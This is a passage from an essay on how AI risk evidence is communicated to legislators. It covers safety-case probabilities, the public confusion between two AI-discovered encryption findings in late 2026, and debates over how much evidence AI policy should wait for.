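If the reviewers are 90 percent confident in each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, their confidence that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Someone who reads "we are 90 percent confident in every step" will probably expect a higher figure. The remaining 34 percent is the probability that at least one premise is false, in which case the argument no longer supports its conclusion. It is easy to mistake this for the probability of a cyberattack, but the model may be harmless even if a premise is false.

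In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, and the Future of Life Institute produced a briefing book on AI for legislators. Its readers decide whether the law should require a safety case, who should review it and what happens if the reviewers reject it, not whether to release a particular model. For decisions about the law, the full tree of claims and evidence in a safety case would mostly be a burden, and a legislator would learn more from its weakest premise. For example, if reviewers doubt that testers can draw out everything a model can do, legislators have a reason to fund better testing or to require monitoring after release.

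Readers have to take the shorter document more on trust, because they can't see what its writers left out. The Future of Life Institute also hosts the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so legislators have reason to ask what a group that opposes a prohibition would have put in the same pages. A safety case, by contrast, shows its reasoning, but the company that wants to release the model usually writes it.

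### Two findings about encryption

In late 2026 the same few officials and experts had to explain two AI discoveries about encryption within a week, and the public confused the two discoveries. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on public-key methods such as RSA, which depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve quickly enough to be useful. A large quantum computer, which doesn't yet exist, could solve them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacements called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

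An unreleased Claude model found a quantum method of attacking some lattice problems, a discovery relevant to the cryptography meant to replace older methods still in use. Anthropic published it with related results in four papers on November 30. In a joint statement with Anthropic on December 5, OpenAI disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

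Different people heard about each discovery first. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses in existing methods and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, learned of these weaknesses from its US partner through classified channels. Anthropic sent the lattice results to several outside cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, and the US government also received drafts.

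Congress seems to have been a lower priority for briefing. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that hours before the papers appeared, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing on whether advanced AI could break encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the committee's staff in April. Either the companies had not told the committee's members about the new findings, or those who knew had not told Walkinshaw and Thompson enough.

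### A week of rumours

The secret leaked over several days. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, dates the first public speculation to November 25, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic discoveries. On November 29 Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title, a digital fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Because he had not added random text before hashing it, the title was much easier to guess, and someone had worked it out by the next morning.

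Elon Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method widely used in banking. Metz notes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15 percent amid the rumours. Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claims, according to *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* in The Straits Times.

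About two dozen cryptographers had formed the expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), that weekend. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same evening as the papers, found that the attack fell far short of breaking NIST's standards and recommended that organisations continue moving to them.

Their reasoning depends on the word "asymptotic", which describes how the number of steps a method needs grows as a problem gets larger. If solving a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If the number of steps is instead *n* raised to the power of its base-2 logarithm, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The number of steps in Anthropic's method grows at roughly this slower rate, so on a big enough problem it needs fewer steps than any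 method whose number of steps grows exponentially.

These simple formulas leave out the very large constants in the real attack. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The earlier attacks are also impractical, but they need far fewer operations. NIST strengthens its standards by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, and the new method gains its advantage only as *n* grows.

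A legislator who hears that an algorithm is "asymptotically faster" will reasonably assume it is faster in practice. CIRG helped by putting the practical conclusion in italics and moving the formulas to footnotes. But it also called the scale of the attack "galactic", a term computer scientists use for methods that outperform others only on problems too large ever to arise. An aide could easily read the word as "enormous" and conclude that the attack was enormously powerful.

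ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that one panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards. The panel therefore had some interest in the outcome, but the papers were public, so cryptographers with no connection to the standards could check the panel's conclusion.

### What the agencies told the public

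On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US government networks, urged the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. It mentioned discoveries by AI companies but did not describe them. NIST (2026) and the NCSC responded on December 3, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave their explanation on December 5. The table lists separately what each organization said about the two discoveries.

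| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in methods now in use |
|---|---|---|
| CIRG, November 30 | Far short of breaking the new standards | Not discussed |
| NSA, December 2 | Still recommends lattice-based standards | A "significant threat"; move faster |
| NIST, December 3 | Remains confident in the new standards | Move faster, starting with critical systems |
| NCSC, December 3 | No real threat (in an earlier statement) | New and valid, but not an immediate threat; deadlines unchanged |
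| OpenAI and Anthropic, December 5 | Unrelated to the other weaknesses | Not an immediate threat to the public |

Everyone in the last column was trying to be both urgent and reassuring, and small differences in wording matter. The NSA's phrase "significant threat" comes from CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies stated jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. OpenAI and Anthropic denied an immediate threat "to the public", which does not rule out one to governments. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, went furthest and told journalists that "there is no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and thought it would remain "the domain of national security".

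They may all have meant the same thing, but an aide with only the public statements could not tell. None of the statements included a probability or a date by which an attack might become practical.

The advice on timing differed more clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. NIST will publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods but has given no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the start of 2031 for the highest-priority work. It advised "urgent action" in its headline, while its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. The schedules may differ for good reasons, since an AI company can change its own software faster than a country can replace its hardware. But a British minister had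 to explain to voters why 2031 was soon enough when the companies that found the problem were aiming for 2027.

### How the two findings became one

The NSA did not describe the discoveries, so the lattice papers, published two days earlier, seemed the obvious explanation. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who could not tell from the text whether somebody had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the existing methods or the NSA was worried about lattices. NIST opened its statement by mentioning "Recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA" together, and only a careful reader would notice that it expressed confidence only in relation to Anthropic's published research. Whitehouse cleared this up by telling journalists that the new discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not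 in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers.

The confusion was dangerous because weaknesses in existing methods are a reason to switch sooner, whereas a weakness in the replacements, if it could be exploited in practice, would be a reason to wait for better ones. A hospital manager who heard only that AI had damaged post-quantum encryption might postpone the switch and stay on the methods that worried the NSA. CIRG had foreseen such delays and warned that they would prolong reliance on weaker systems.

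Informed commentators could also be wrong. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) concluded from the lattice assessment that there was "plenty of time" for the switch. That conclusion follows from the lattice papers, but the article appeared a day after the NSA had asked for the switch to be accelerated immediately because of the other discovery.

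The warning had become simpler and more frightening by the time it reached British politics. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that US technology firms had warned that the encryption underpinning the internet "is no longer safe". The passage it quotes from the firms only urges organisations to speed up the switch to post-quantum encryption. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said that privacy "may disappear" and that the 2031 deadline was too far off. Whitehouse had said that the public should not worry about their bank accounts, and that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

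Cryptographers disagree about who was to blame for the rumours. Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft of the lattice research, reassured the public before its release that it did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why Anthropic had left that job to "random folks like me". Knodel puts more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers.

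Kobeissi has the better case on the lattice papers. Anthropic could have announced on November 29 that its forthcoming results concerned lattices and had no practical effect, without revealing the method. But a broader reassurance would have been harder to give honestly. The companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, but the NSA based its December 2 warning on those discoveries, so Anthropic very probably knew about the weaknesses in existing methods when it published the lattice papers. It wrote then that "the results" had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true of the four papers, but many readers must have concluded that today's systems were safe.

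The public could therefore examine only the less important discovery and had to take the other on trust. There are good reasons to withhold a working attack. Several bodies also vouched for the finding, although the NCSC had learned of it from the US government, and it is unclear how many of the others had checked the mathematics. The companies could have said much earlier that there were two discoveries, one about old methods and one about new ones. Saying so would have given an attacker little beyond what the NSA had already published, and it would have prevented most of the confusion.

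### How much evidence policy should wait for

Governments asked organisations to spend money based on evidence that the organisations could not see. Researchers have argued about how far policy should get ahead of public evidence, and part of the argument is about who benefits from waiting.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence but argue that setting the standard too high makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. Evidence accumulates fastest about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and companies decide much of what outsiders can study. Too high a standard would therefore lead governments to neglect extinction and slow social changes even if the danger were real. They add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in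 order to delay regulation. Kayser-Bril uses the tobacco comparison to criticize companies that warn of future dangers. The analogy shows that an industry can exploit uncertainty but doesn't establish which side of the AI debate is doing so.

Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

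In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that scientific evidence should inform policy, and they want policymakers to work out what counts as credible evidence. They also argue that policy should help generate that evidence through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring for harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

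The two groups therefore have little reason to disagree about transparency. The harder question is whether to restrict what companies may build before the new evidence arrives. Supporters of a high standard can reply to Casper and colleagues that a bad rule is difficult to repeal and may give false comfort, since officials who have passed a law tend to think they have dealt with the problem. The other side replies that an unnecessary disclosure rule creates some needless paperwork, while the lack of a necessary one may leave a government with no warning. This argument is persuasive for disclosure but much weaker for a ban on superintelligence, which would sacrifice large benefits if the danger turned out to be small.

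The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the consequences of being wrong. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, it is worth taking once the probability of the loss exceeds 2 percent. If the precaution cost $25 billion, the probability would have to exceed 50 percent. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely to come soon and little can go wrong in the meantime.

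The encryption case fits this reasoning. On November 29 the evidence for a break in RSA-2048 consisted of rumours, and a government that had shut down online banking would have done great harm for nothing. On December 2 the public evidence was still thin, but the request was to bring forward a change that governments had already planned. The change is not cheap, because some old hardware will have to be replaced, but organisations would have had to pay most of that cost eventually. Acting early therefore risked less than it would have for a wholly new policy. AI policy has few existing plans that could be brought forward in this way. Legislators could create some by passing laws now that take effect only when a stated warning sign appears, such as a model that can copy itself to outside computers without help.

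### Whether anyone tested the documents

None of the organisations behind these documents appears to have published a test of whether officials understood them. The safety report's contributors and advisers commented on its content, but expert review can't show how a hurried minister will interpret "some experts". Downloads and mentions in speeches show only that a document reached somebody. The evidence is better for the climate panel, because outside researchers such as Budescu have tested its probability terms, though on members of the public rather than officials.

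Long reports take enough time to write that their summaries can be tested before publication. Bengio and colleagues could give a draft summary to 20 legislative aides and ask each how likely experts think a loss of control is, and how much the experts disagree. If the aides' answers about likelihood ranged from "almost impossible" to "probable", the summary would need numbers or clearer words.

Emergency statements leave much less time for testing, but outsiders had the lattice results for two weeks before publication. The companies and agencies could have shown drafts of both announcements to a few cleared officials who had not worked on them, and asked which systems an organisation should replace first and whether it should wait for new standards. If an official had answered that the new standards were broken, the companies and agencies would have discovered the confusion before it reached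 the public.
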